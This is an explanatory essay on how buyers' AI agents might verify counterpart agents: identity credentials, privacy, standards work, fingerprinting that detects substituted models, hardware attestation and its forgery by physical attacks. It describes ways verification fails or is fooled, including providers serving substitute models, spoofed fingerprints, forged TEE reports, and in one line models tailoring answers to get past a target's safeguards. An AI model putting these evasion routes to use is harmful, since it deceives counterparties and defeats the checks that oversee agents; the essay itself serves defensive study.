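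An accepted mandate shows that the buyer authorised this purchase on these terms, but not that the wholesaler has the servers or that the purchasing agent chose a sensible supplier. Other payment protocols handle related tasks. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, standardises the checkout.

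### Records that both companies can use

Each company has a log of its own agent's actions, but if the order goes wrong, the two logs may disagree about, for example, whether the deposit was refundable. Either company could also have edited its log after the dispute began. A signed mandate and a signed receipt that contain the same hash are better evidence, because neither company could have produced both alone.

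The hash is evidence only of the data it covers, so the signatures don't help if the agents discussed refunds in a chat and the order has no field for them. To reconstruct the rest, each side would need to keep the messages, the delegation credentials, the public keys it used, and the time and result of each revocation check. A later check of the issuer's website might show only that a key is no longer there, not whether it was valid on the night of the order.

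Sub-agents make this harder still because, as Chan and colleagues note, an OAuth token can't link them to the agent that created them. An agent ID can record that link. The records are also sensitive, because they can contain prices, personal data and the reasons for a decision.

### Real names without recourse

Identity binding can correctly link an agent to a company that has no money. Registering a company is cheap in many countries, and a fraudster can get a genuine registration, domain and credential for a firm that exists only to collect deposits. If the company register publishes the information, the buyer's agent can check when the company was founded, whether it has filed accounts and who owns it. A wholesaler that registered last month and has no accounts may still be honest, but a buyer with a claim against it may recover nothing.

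A credential can also name a real person who has lent or sold their identity, knows little about the agent, and may have no assets. Theft has the same effect without the owner's knowledge. Chan and colleagues warn that IDs that depend on certificate authorities inherit those authorities' weaknesses. An issuer could check whether one identity is behind an implausible number of agents, but each party that deals with those agents sees only its own transactions.

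NIST describes a more casual form of borrowing, in which people give an agent their own password because that is the quickest way to make it work. It also criticises API keys and bearer tokens, credentials that work for anyone who has a copy. It recommends tying tokens to a key, so that a thief who copies a token also needs the private key. This prevents much theft but not lending, because a lender can run the borrower's agent under the lender's name.

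Some operators are solvent and correctly identified but are based where the buyer can't enforce a judgment. Even where a foreign court would help, suing over a $3,600 deposit could easily cost more than the deposit. In these cases, finding another party that answers for the agent may help the buyer more than verifying the operator further. If an insurer or trading platform in the buyer's own country has accepted liability for the agent, the buyer can claim against it and leave it to pursue the operator. A deposit held by a third party can also spare the buyer from having to sue abroad.

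### The privacy objection

The more reliably a credential identifies whoever is behind an agent, the more easily services can link that person's activities. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, argues that this is a bigger problem with agents than with ordinary web tracking, because agents' requests can reveal what a person is trying to achieve. Visits to several airline websites reveal much less than an instruction to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets someone to a job interview without their employer finding out. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

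Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential show only some of the facts in it. In a common design, the issuer hashes each fact together with a random value and signs the list of hashes. To prove one fact, the holder reveals it with its random value, and the checking agent hashes the two together and looks for the result in the list. Without the random value, a seller could find a hidden spending limit by hashing every plausible amount. But the signed list is the same each time, so two sellers that compare records can still tell that they dealt with the same customer. The holder can avoid this by getting a batch of credentials and using each one once, but that means more work for the issuer.

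Another option is a pseudonym that an authority can trace to a real identity. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary hold that identity, and reveal or use it when a counterparty needs recourse. The name stays hidden in everyday dealings. Internet providers already do something similar when they give customer information to criminal investigators. The weak point is the intermediary, because both thieves and governments would value its database. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and under what conditions.

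Often the counterpart doesn't need to know who authorized an agent. Flanagan points out that an agent can show that it has authority for an action without showing who gave it. If a bank guarantees the payment for a flight, the booking site can rely on the guarantee, though the airline may need the passenger's name for other reasons. South and colleagues suggest a compatible approach, in which a person has separate credentials for work and private life, each with its own permissions.

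These replies work well for buyers who pay at once. They work less well for the overnight wholesaler, which wants money now for servers it will deliver later. The buyer carries the risk until delivery, and a company that sells to the public has little reason to object to giving its name. I think the privacy objection is strong for individuals but weak for businesses that ask strangers for deposits.

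### Where official work stands

Governments and standards bodies agree that agents need identities, but most of their work is still guidance or draft.

| Work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US concept paper on agent identity (Booth and colleagues) | Draft from February; the project is still in preparation |
| US guidelines on protecting access tokens (NIST) | Final since September 15; guidance |
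| "Traceable identity" principle from an international meeting in Singapore | Published in July; not binding |
| Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI | Published; voluntary |
| China's agent registration platform | Planned |
| Chinese national standards for agent identity | In development |
| IETF work on delegation and traceability | Under discussion |

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a US concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE to agents. It requests public comment on how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie that action back to a human's approval. It covers agents inside enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so it doesn't cover the overnight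 offer.

Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November conference talk, that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published two blog posts, the August one on bad habits and an October one by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. Galluzzo calls the demonstration project planned, but the centre's own page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed it as potential in mid-November. The finished token guidelines, which NIST (2026) announced in September, are meant to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers, but they don't create an identity scheme for agents.

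The report from the Singapore meeting in May had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of its ten principles for managing the risks of agents is traceable identity. Under this principle, each agentic system should have a unique, verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials limited in scope and time. The report also recommends that model developers signal major changes so that others can check the agent again, that deployers manage the credentials, and that cloud platforms tie them to a trusted environment so that stolen ones don't work elsewhere. Singapore's own framework also calls for organisations to track individual agents and establish who is accountable for each.

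China's plan is the most centralised. A 2026 implementation guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a platform where anyone could look up an agent's developer, deployment, declared capabilities and compliance certification. A national standards committee is working on identity codes for agents and rules for registering them and issuing their credentials. The platform could give strangers the general registry they now lack, at least for agents in China, but foreign counterparts would still have to decide how far to trust its entries.

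At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth and workload identity groups held a joint session. Flanagan reports that they discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it, which existing practice often leaves vague. A separate exploratory session covered delegation and tracing agents' interactions. That session matters more to the purchasing agent than most of the official work, because a shared format for delegation chains would let it check a stranger's authority without a prior contract.

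Consumers' agents will probably be the last to get proper credentials. A company can require its own agents to use them, but it has little control over its customers' agents and may not recognise them as agents. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is looking at ways to give agents credentials linked to their users, and NIST describes that work as early-stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents until the secure method is easy to use.

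## Checking which model is answering from its outputs

Suppose the buyer's agent knows who runs the supplier's agent and what that agent is allowed to do. The supplier's agent also has a card that lists its model as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A signature on the card doesn't confirm that the agent runs this model. The simplest check is to ask the agent which model it is, but its answer is very weak evidence.

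A model can't inspect its own weights, so when asked which model it is, it answers from patterns in its training data or from its instructions, and either can be wrong. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. Given a suitable system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), every substitute model in the study claimed to be the advertised one.

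*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists several kinds of identity confusion. Besides misidentifying itself, a model may claim another model's abilities or link to that model's documentation. *STEMMA* (2026) found that when models named the wrong developer under adversarial questioning, they mostly named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A claim to be a famous model is therefore weaker evidence than a claim to be an obscure one.

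### Why the model may not be the advertised one

An AI agent's operator often rents the underlying model from a provider. The operator requests a model by name and receives only text, so it could unknowingly give others a false name. Serving a different or altered model under the advertised name is called model substitution. Providers can profit from this because customers pay for the advertised model, while the provider's costs depend on the model it actually runs. Smaller models cost less to run, and so do quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits.

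In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin ran the first large check of this kind, described in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They compared answers from 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers. One company's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another developer's model, did. The test couldn't show why an endpoint differed, and only two of the companies had disclosed changes that affect outputs.

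Unofficial resellers look worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. They started with the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences, then searched GitHub for other projects using the same endpoints. They found 17 services in 187 research papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services.

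The team then tested eight models at each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all, between September and December 2025. It used LLMmap, a program that recognises a model from its answers to a fixed set of queries. Eleven endpoints (46%) failed because their answers matched another model better than the advertised one, and three more were unusually far from the official version. At two services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model whose weights are public, and one of the two charged OpenAI's full price for it. Price didn't predict how much accuracy the customer lost. The three services aren't a random sample, so the 46% failure rate is not an estimate for the whole market.

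Zhang and colleagues measured LLMmap's error rates by setting up six endpoints where they knew which model was answering. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 providers were substituting models, a buyer who tested all 1,000 would correctly flag about 48 providers and wrongly flag about 29, so nearly four in ten accusations would be false.

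### Comparing two sets of answers

Most of these methods compare the answers from an endpoint with reference answers from a trusted copy of the claimed model. Suppose the question is "Name a colour". The reference model answers blue 70% of the time, green 20% and red 10%. The endpoint answers blue 40%, green 35% and red 25%. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the differences:

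½ × (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30

This means that 30% of the endpoint's answers would have to change for the two distributions to match.

Whether a distance of 0.30 is large depends on the number of answers. If each side gave 20, the counts are 14, 4 and 2 against 8, 7 and 5. To find out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large, the tester pools the 40 answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 20 and measures the distance again. About 13% of all possible shuffles give a distance of 0.30 or more. Testers commonly reject a match only when that figure is below 5%, which here would take a distance of about 0.40, so they wouldn't reject this endpoint.

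With 100 answers on each side and the same percentages, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 reaches 0.30, and the test rejects the claimed model. A test that doesn't reject may have had too few answers, so its power (the probability that it detects a real difference) matters. The 5% limit also means that about one in 20 endpoints that do serve the claimed model will fail.

Whole sentences are harder to count than colours because two answers are rarely identical. Gao and colleagues therefore measure how similar two answers are, position by position, and combine three averages:

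gap = (similarity within the reference answers) + (similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal, so the gap is close to zero. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77% against quantised and watermarked versions of the same model. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but it distinguished the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-parameter version only 75% of the time. An audit cost less than a dollar.

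### Fingerprints from 2026

A model fingerprint is a statistical pattern in a model's outputs that can identify it. Some of the clearest patterns appear when models are asked for something random, because they are poor at randomness. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 favours 47 and Llama 3.3 favours 53, while Qwen3-Max gave 42 all 30 times it was asked. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages, using about 326,000 requests that cost $34.44 in total.

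To verify a claim, Bruckner measures the distance between an endpoint's answers and the reference, and accepts the claim if the distance is below a threshold. A stricter threshold accepts fewer substitutes but rejects more honest endpoints. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, each was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 queries. The method excludes models that always reason before answering, because their final word comes from a different process.

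Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asks for ordinary one-word answers, such as a sound or a poet. The method works because each model has odd answers that it repeats. One model names "petrichor" as a smell where most name "lavender", and will probably do so again. Each candidate model m gets a score for the answers the endpoint gave:

score(m) = sum over the answers of log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

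Here n is how many times model m gave that answer in earlier sampling, N is how many times it answered the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers across all models. The 0.1 keeps a single new answer from ruling a model out. The candidate with the highest score is chosen as the match. If the endpoint is running a model that isn't on the list, this method will misidentify it as the most similar model that is.

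Parikh applied this to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave answers so unlike Maverick's that Maverick ranked 91st of 94 models as a match. Google's Gemma 4 ranked first, and the endpoint called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies. The bills were the best confirmation, because models split text into tokens differently. The endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three messages, which matches Gemma 4's counts exactly, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it served Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. The endpoint was gone from the marketplace within a week of OpenRouter confirming the counts.

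The low failure rate on OpenRouter and the high rate at unofficial resellers come from different methods, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, an operator that buys from a documented marketplace probably runs a much smaller risk.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use natural prompts and need only one answer to each. The checker runs the claimed model on its own hardware and calculates how improbable each returned answer is under that model:

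z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, so rare tokens have high values. An honest provider may use a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, and this shifts all the scores together, so the method first finds the temperature that centres them on zero. It then counts the answers with a score (z) above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a set threshold, which was between five and eight out of 200 in the main tests. Counting individual answers makes the method suitable for detecting a provider that substitutes another model only some of the time.

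Two further methods try to identify a model by what it does. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendars, and records which one it picks. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, a method for coding agents. LIDAR records whether a model tests its edits, how it recovers from a failed command, and what it does when a specification and a test conflict.

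| Method | Answers per check | Published result | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token distributions (Bruckner) | About 120 | 10.6% equal error rate | A trusted reference for the claimed model |
| One-word answers (Parikh) | 40 | Right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials | Stored answers from every candidate |
| Likelihood tails (Mei and colleagues) | 200 | Power of at least 69% against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings; at most 6.9% false alarms on 26 ordinary honest endpoints | The claimed model's weights and a GPU |
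| Tool choices (AgentProv) | 1,000 | Rejected all 630 pairs of different models | A trusted reference and the chance to offer its own tools |
| Coding behaviour (LIDAR) | Six coding tasks | 91–99% among 24 known models; about 80% balanced accuracy once unknown models are included | Control of the software around the model |

The first four cost less than a dollar per endpoint in provider charges, so money is rarely the obstacle.

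### Where the tests fail

A system prompt changes a model's wording without changing its weights, so a test that compares outputs can wrongly report a different model. This is a serious weakness for checking agents, since almost every agent has a system prompt. The AgentProv team compared five models' answers under each of three system messages with their answers under none. The model equality test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and even a single space as the system message caused this error for three of the models. AgentProv made one such error, because a changed prompt seldom changes which tool a model picks. In Parikh's tests, a one-line prompt cut accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, API-TAIL flagged a provider that openly adds its own prompt.

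It is unclear whether a quantised or fine-tuned version counts as the same model. Gao and colleagues could usually tell when a model had been fine-tuned for one pass through 1,000 examples, but a company may have good reasons to fine-tune the model it advertises. API-TAIL nearly always passed versions with 4-bit weights when answers were short, but flagged some of them in more than a third of audits when answers were long. Heavy retraining can also hide a model's origin. Bruckner found that one Nvidia model built on Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

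Different serving software can change a model's answers even when the weights are identical. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and in ten pairs the outputs differed as much as those of some different models. Some of those providers may have substituted another model, but updated weights or caching could have the same effect. Settings can also change the answers. One endpoint in Parikh's audit advertised Kimi K2.5 but looked like the older Kimi K2. Genuine K2.5 endpoints also looked like K2 when Parikh turned their reasoning off, so the most likely explanation is that the endpoint was running K2.5 with reasoning off.

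Routing is harder to detect because the genuine model answers some of the requests. AgentProv stopped detecting a cheaper GPT model once the genuine one handled about half of them. API-TAIL does better, but similar models remain difficult to distinguish. When the previous release of Qwen replaced the current one in 10% of short answers, API-TAIL detected the substitution 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% of the time with 400. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, which estimates the share of requests that go to another model and the number of queries needed to determine this. None of these tests can show the buyer which model wrote the single message containing the offer.

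Long conversations can cause a check to miss a substituted model or to flag the right model as a substitute. Tian found that a model continuing another model's conversation takes on that model's style. When DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet, a text classifier detected the switch 97% of the time if DeepSeek had written all the replies, but only 72% of the time if Sonnet had written the first four. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from Sonnet's developer, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. Agents often work from text that other models wrote, so these errors could occur without any intent to deceive.

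A long conversation history also changes an honest model's answers. When asked for a random digit, Gemma answered 3 in 94% of fresh chats but 7 in 77% of long ones. When the reference answers came from fresh chats, a test using random-number questions wrongly flagged an honest Sonnet in 28% of long sessions and an honest Gemma in all of them. The model equality test rejected each of the nine honest models more than half the time.

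Tian's remedy, LINEUP, sends the same conversation history to the official model several times and checks whether the suspect reply stands out from the official ones. With four official replies, an honest reply will be the least typical of the five one time in five by chance. A single turn can therefore detect at most 25% of substitutions at the 5% significance level, even with a perfect scoring method. Over four turns, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions, using 16 official calls that cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

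Fingerprints can also be spoofed, so a match is weaker evidence when the provider has a motive to deceive and expects a test.

### What the buyer's agent could check during the deal

Nearly all these results assume that the checker can send its own prompts directly to the model, as often as it likes. The buyer's agent has perhaps six messages about servers, which the supplier's agent wrote under a system prompt that the buyer can't see. The buyer's agent could ask it to name a poet, a smell and a reptile, but a well-configured sales agent would probably steer the conversation back to hardware. Even with answers to five such questions, Parikh's method would identify the right model only 28% of the time, and that figure is for models without a system prompt.

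The other methods don't fit this situation any better. AgentProv detected 37% of mismatches with 25 queries, and it requires giving the supplier's agent a new set of tools, which the buyer's agent can't do. LIDAR requires the checker to run the agent's software on its own machine. API-TAIL could in principle score ordinary business messages, but it needs about 200 of them and is sensitive to added prompts. LINEUP needs the whole history the model received, including the system prompt and tool call results.

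The buyer's agent may not be able to identify the other model reliably from its style. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, gave models a single answer and asked which family of models had written it. Many were more than 90% accurate with their own family, but average accuracy was 34% for models released before the judge's training data ended and 15% for newer ones. Those judges date from mid-2025 or earlier and current models may do better, but every judge will keep meeting models newer than its training data.

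Watching an agent do ordinary work may eventually reveal more about which model it runs on than asking it test questions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of AI-driven attacks, identifies both the model and its harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls. It uses a trap that looks like a system for updating a fleet of machines, and each test is a normal step of that job. Harnesses differ in how they shorten tool output, whether they run several calls at once and how they retry after a refusal. A wholesaler's ordering system could observe similar details about a buyer's agent that uses it, but the buyer's agent sees far less of the wholesaler's AI when the two only exchange messages.

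Fingerprinting is therefore more useful before the deal, when someone with better access does it. The wholesaler can test its own provider before publishing a model name, then repeat the test regularly. A marketplace could test the agents it lists and sign a dated result. From either test, the buyer would learn which model the service was running on the day of the test. Showing which weights produced a particular answer requires hardware or cryptographic proof.

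### What the model's name would say about conduct

Identifying the model correctly doesn't show how capable the agent is. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% at Google's own endpoint. The team suspects that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning budget to save money.

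An agent's conduct depends even more on its operator's instructions and choice of tools, which the model's name doesn't reveal. The name does let the buyer look up known weaknesses and published safety results, which are useful only if they apply to the version and settings in use. It also gives some idea of the agent's bargaining skill, which affected prices in Project Deal. An operator might therefore set firmer limits before its agent negotiates with a stronger model.

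An operator that won't tell strangers which model it runs may just be careful, so its refusal is weak evidence of dishonesty. Choi and colleagues told some models which model they were dealing with. Their explanations improved when they were helping the other model with maths problems, and weaker partners solved up to 10% more. But the same knowledge also helped some models tailor answers to a judge's preferences and get past a target's safeguards.

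For a $3,600 deposit on servers, which model the other agent runs matters much less than who will refund the money. The model would matter more if the buyer were paying the other agent for analysis or code, because a cheaper substitute could produce worse work at the full price.

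## Checking software and model weights through hardware attestation

To learn which program and weights produced a particular answer, the buyer's agent needs evidence from the machine that ran them. Many server processors can provide this evidence through a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the cloud company's software. A TEE can also sign a report of which program it loaded. In remote attestation, someone elsewhere requests and checks that report.

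Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 poll of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations used such protection in production and 57% were testing it.

### From loaded program to signed report

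Suppose the wholesaler runs its sales agent in a TEE on a rented cloud server and has published the program. The buyer's agent can check it in six steps, most of which require trusting someone.

1. The processor measures the program. As the server loads the sales agent, the processor hashes the software and its starting settings. The result is called the measurement. The buyer has to trust the chip and its firmware to hash what they actually load. With a virtual machine, the processor may hash only the first piece of software, which then hashes the next piece before starting it. The buyer has to trust each piece that hashes another.
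2. The buyer's agent sends a fresh random number as a challenge, so an old report won't do. The buyer relies only on its own software here.
3. The chip signs a report. The sales agent generates a new key pair and gives the processor a hash of the public key, together with the buyer's random number. The processor adds the measurement and its firmware version, then signs everything with an attestation key. The buyer has to trust that nobody has extracted this key.
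4. The buyer's agent follows the certificates. The attestation key has a certificate, which leads through others to a root key that Intel or AMD publishes. The buyer trusts the manufacturer to certify only genuine chips. Its agent should also reject outdated firmware and any machine in debug mode, which lets the host read protected memory.
5. The buyer's agent compares the measurement with the published one. A match shows that the server loaded the published program. The buyer still relies on whoever read the source code, and on that code really producing the published hash.
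6. The two agents use the new key to encrypt the rest of the conversation. Only the program that generated the key should be able to read it.

The fifth step is often the weakest in practice. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain network on TEEs, compares the three largest cloud companies. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected virtual machines and signs the measurements, but it doesn't publish the source code. Microsoft has published the source code of the layer beneath its customers' machines, but outsiders can't confirm that the running copy came from it. Amazon's Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, and its report is only a statement that Amazon signs. Customers of all three therefore end up trusting the cloud company.

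A matching measurement describes the program only as it was when the server loaded it. The measurement stays the same if an intruder gets in through a bug in the program, or if the model obeys an instruction hidden in an email.

### One report for code, model and tools

Attestation designed for ordinary programs covers too little of an AI agent. The main processor protects its own memory, but large models usually run on a graphics processor (GPU). The agent's behaviour also depends on its weights, prompt and tools. Bodea, Misono and colleagues built Omega, which covers these parts together (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). It uses Nvidia's H100, a GPU with a confidential mode that protects its memory from the host and encrypts its traffic with the main processor.

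When Omega starts, it requests a signed report from the GPU, checks the report and sets up an encrypted link. When a customer sends a challenge, Omega hashes the GPU's report and includes the hash in the data that the main processor signs. The processor's signature then covers the GPU's report too, and the customer can verify both chips.

Omega also hashes the agent's code, its tools, the policy that limits what it may call, the model's weights and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model). It combines these hashes into a single identity. For each request, it adds hashes of the input and the result, so a customer can check which weights produced a given answer.

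Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can store and reuse these results, so the 25.5-second total matters little for a sales agent that runs for weeks. Attesting the input and output of each request adds about 0.2 seconds. Excluding hashing time, each turn of an agent's work took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter way of separating programs.

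Bodea and colleagues measured this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their prototype lacked the design's checked start-up sequence and hardware isolation between agents, although they estimate that the isolation would add at most 0.03%. They also used an automated tool to prove that a valid report means a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, and the design doesn't defend against physical attacks.

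The wholesaler's stock database and payment service would probably run outside Omega. Forough and colleagues warn that protecting one component doesn't protect the others, and they list attestation across chains of agents as an open problem. If the sales agent passes the deposit to a payment sub-agent on another machine, the buyer needs a second attestation report and evidence that the two agents are part of the same system.

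Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, instead put the agent's configuration into its identity token. The wholesaler's own issuer records the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the system prompt there. Every request then includes a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiving company compares the report with the token. This catches changes that signatures miss, because an agent keeps the same key when somebody swaps its model or edits its prompt.

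In the simulation, this check stopped every model swap. Without it, none were stopped, because the replacement model did the work it was given. The check also raised the share of edited prompts that the system stopped from 27% to 100%. Before it was added, an edited prompt failed only when the model refused to follow it. The simulation used old models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so a current model might refuse more often, but the check works the same way with any model. All the checks in ATI together add about 174 microseconds to a request.

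The simulation ran eight companies in one process, so the checking software could see each agent's configuration directly. Between real companies, the report comes from the caller's own host, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI can't detect a false report from a compromised host. A dishonest wholesaler could also send a false report undetected. Unless a TEE produces the report, ATI is therefore most useful for catching unauthorised changes inside an honest company.

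The buyer also can't read the prompt from its hash. The buyer can confirm that the prompt is the approved one, but the wholesaler has good reason not to show it, since it may contain the lowest price the wholesaler will accept. The buyer would have to rely on somebody who has read it.

### Agents that rent a closed model

Many agents can't offer a report that covers the model, because the model runs on another company's servers. The sales agent may be a fairly short program that sends prompts to OpenAI or Anthropic and acts on the replies. If the wholesaler puts that program in a TEE, the report shows which program made the call, but not which weights produced the reply.

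The provider could also run its model in a TEE and send its own report with each reply. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that this would require changing the system that serves the model, which it considers infeasible for most large services. An operator that wants to prove which model it uses can't make that change for its provider.

*VET Your Agent* therefore assumes that the provider is honest and examines whether the agent's operator is. Some operators have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. To show that a reply came from the provider, the operator can use a Web Proof. The operator's software and an independent notary jointly run the TLS connection to the provider, so that neither can complete it alone. Only the operator's software can read the messages. When the connection ends, the notary signs a value that fixes the transcript without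 revealing it. The operator can then show the buyer the model's name and the reply while hiding its own prompt and password. The buyer's agent checks the visible parts against the notary's signature.

In tests, a call with a Web Proof usually took less than three times as long as a direct call. Another method adds almost no delay by sending the call through a small relay program in a TEE, which signs a record of what passed through. However, the relay handles everything as readable text, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it mainly for public data such as price feeds.

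Both methods also fail to detect when the provider has quietly substituted a cheaper model. Only fingerprinting might detect this. The operator could also cheat by requesting ten replies and presenting a valid proof for the one it likes best. *VET Your Agent* guarantees only that the results an operator chooses to deliver are genuine.

Its framework collects this evidence in an Agent Identity Document, which lists each component of the agent and how to verify it. The combined evidence is secure only against attackers that every method can resist. For example, if the model call has a Web Proof but the stock figures come through a TEE, someone who can forge TEE reports can still falsify those figures.

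### Proving or repeating the computation

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trusted hardware. The provider rewrites the model's computation as a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that specific weights and a specific input give the output. The buyer's agent can check the proof quickly. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, which would suit closed models.

Proofs are expensive for the provider. Grigor and colleagues put the cost at 100 to 10,000 times that of running the model, and consider proofs practical only up to about the size of GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. Specialised systems can handle larger models. The 2024 paper on one of them, zkLLM, reports proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model, each taking up to 15 minutes.

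Zero-knowledge proofs of inference were still slow in 2026. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found zkLLM about a hundred times slower than their own TEE-based method. At that ratio, a reply that takes ten seconds with the TEE would take about 17 minutes with a proof.

Their method uses a TEE to check the work of an ordinary GPU that nobody has to trust. A model spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and Freivalds' algorithm can check a product without recomputing it. Suppose the GPU reports that A times B is C. The TEE picks a random vector r and tests whether

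A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the test about 50 million. A wrong C can pass by luck, but each repetition with a new r makes that less likely. Chen and colleagues adapted this kind of test to the rounding errors in a language model's arithmetic and added a check for one step that isn't a matrix product. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the first word of a reply to a long prompt arrived 3.1 to 5.2 times sooner than when the TEE did the protected work itself. Some of these researchers work at Zero Gravity Labs, which is developing verified AI computation.

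Re-execution is simpler in principle. Several independent parties run the same program on the same input, and the buyer accepts the majority's answer. With seven parties, this takes seven times as much computation. All of them need the weights, which rules out closed models. Honest parties also have to get identical results, which is difficult because language models choose words partly at random, and small rounding differences between machines can change a word even when the random choices are fixed. Another version accepts the first result and repeats the computation only if somebody disputes it. This takes less computation but depends on someone having a reason to check.

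The cost ranges below are estimates by Grigor and colleagues from December 2025, except for the ordinary GPU.

| Method | Cost compared with no verification | Models it can handle | Whom the buyer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inside a TEE | 1 to 1.3 times | Current large models, with confidential GPUs | Chip manufacturers and whoever guards the machine |
| TEE checking an ordinary GPU | No comparable figure | Tested on 3 to 14 billion parameters | Manufacturer of the main processor |
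| Cryptographic proof | 100 to 10,000 times | About GPT-2 size; 13 billion parameters with zkLLM | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound |
| Re-execution by N parties | N times | Small programs that give the same result every time | A majority of the parties |
| Web Proof | 2 to 5 times | Any model available over the web | The notary and the provider |

For current models, only the TEE and the Web Proof have low enough overhead for everyday trade, and the Web Proof provides no evidence about the weights. Whether an agent can prove what it runs therefore depends largely on how hard a TEE's report is to forge.

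### Forged reports

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeat TEEs when the attacker has physical access to the server. The WireTap researchers forged SGX reports that passed Intel's standard verification, using equipment that cost under $1,000. WireTap and Battering RAM work only on machines with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on machines with current memory and also costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. TEE.fail also defeats Nvidia's GPU attestation, so an attacker could run an AI model without any protection and still present a valid report.

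TEE.fail describes a forged TDX report with nonsensical measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. With such a report, the wholesaler could claim to run any program, and the buyer's agent would still see genuine certificates and a fresh answer to its challenge.

Neither Intel nor AMD treats this as a flaw it has to fix. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope for the company's products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

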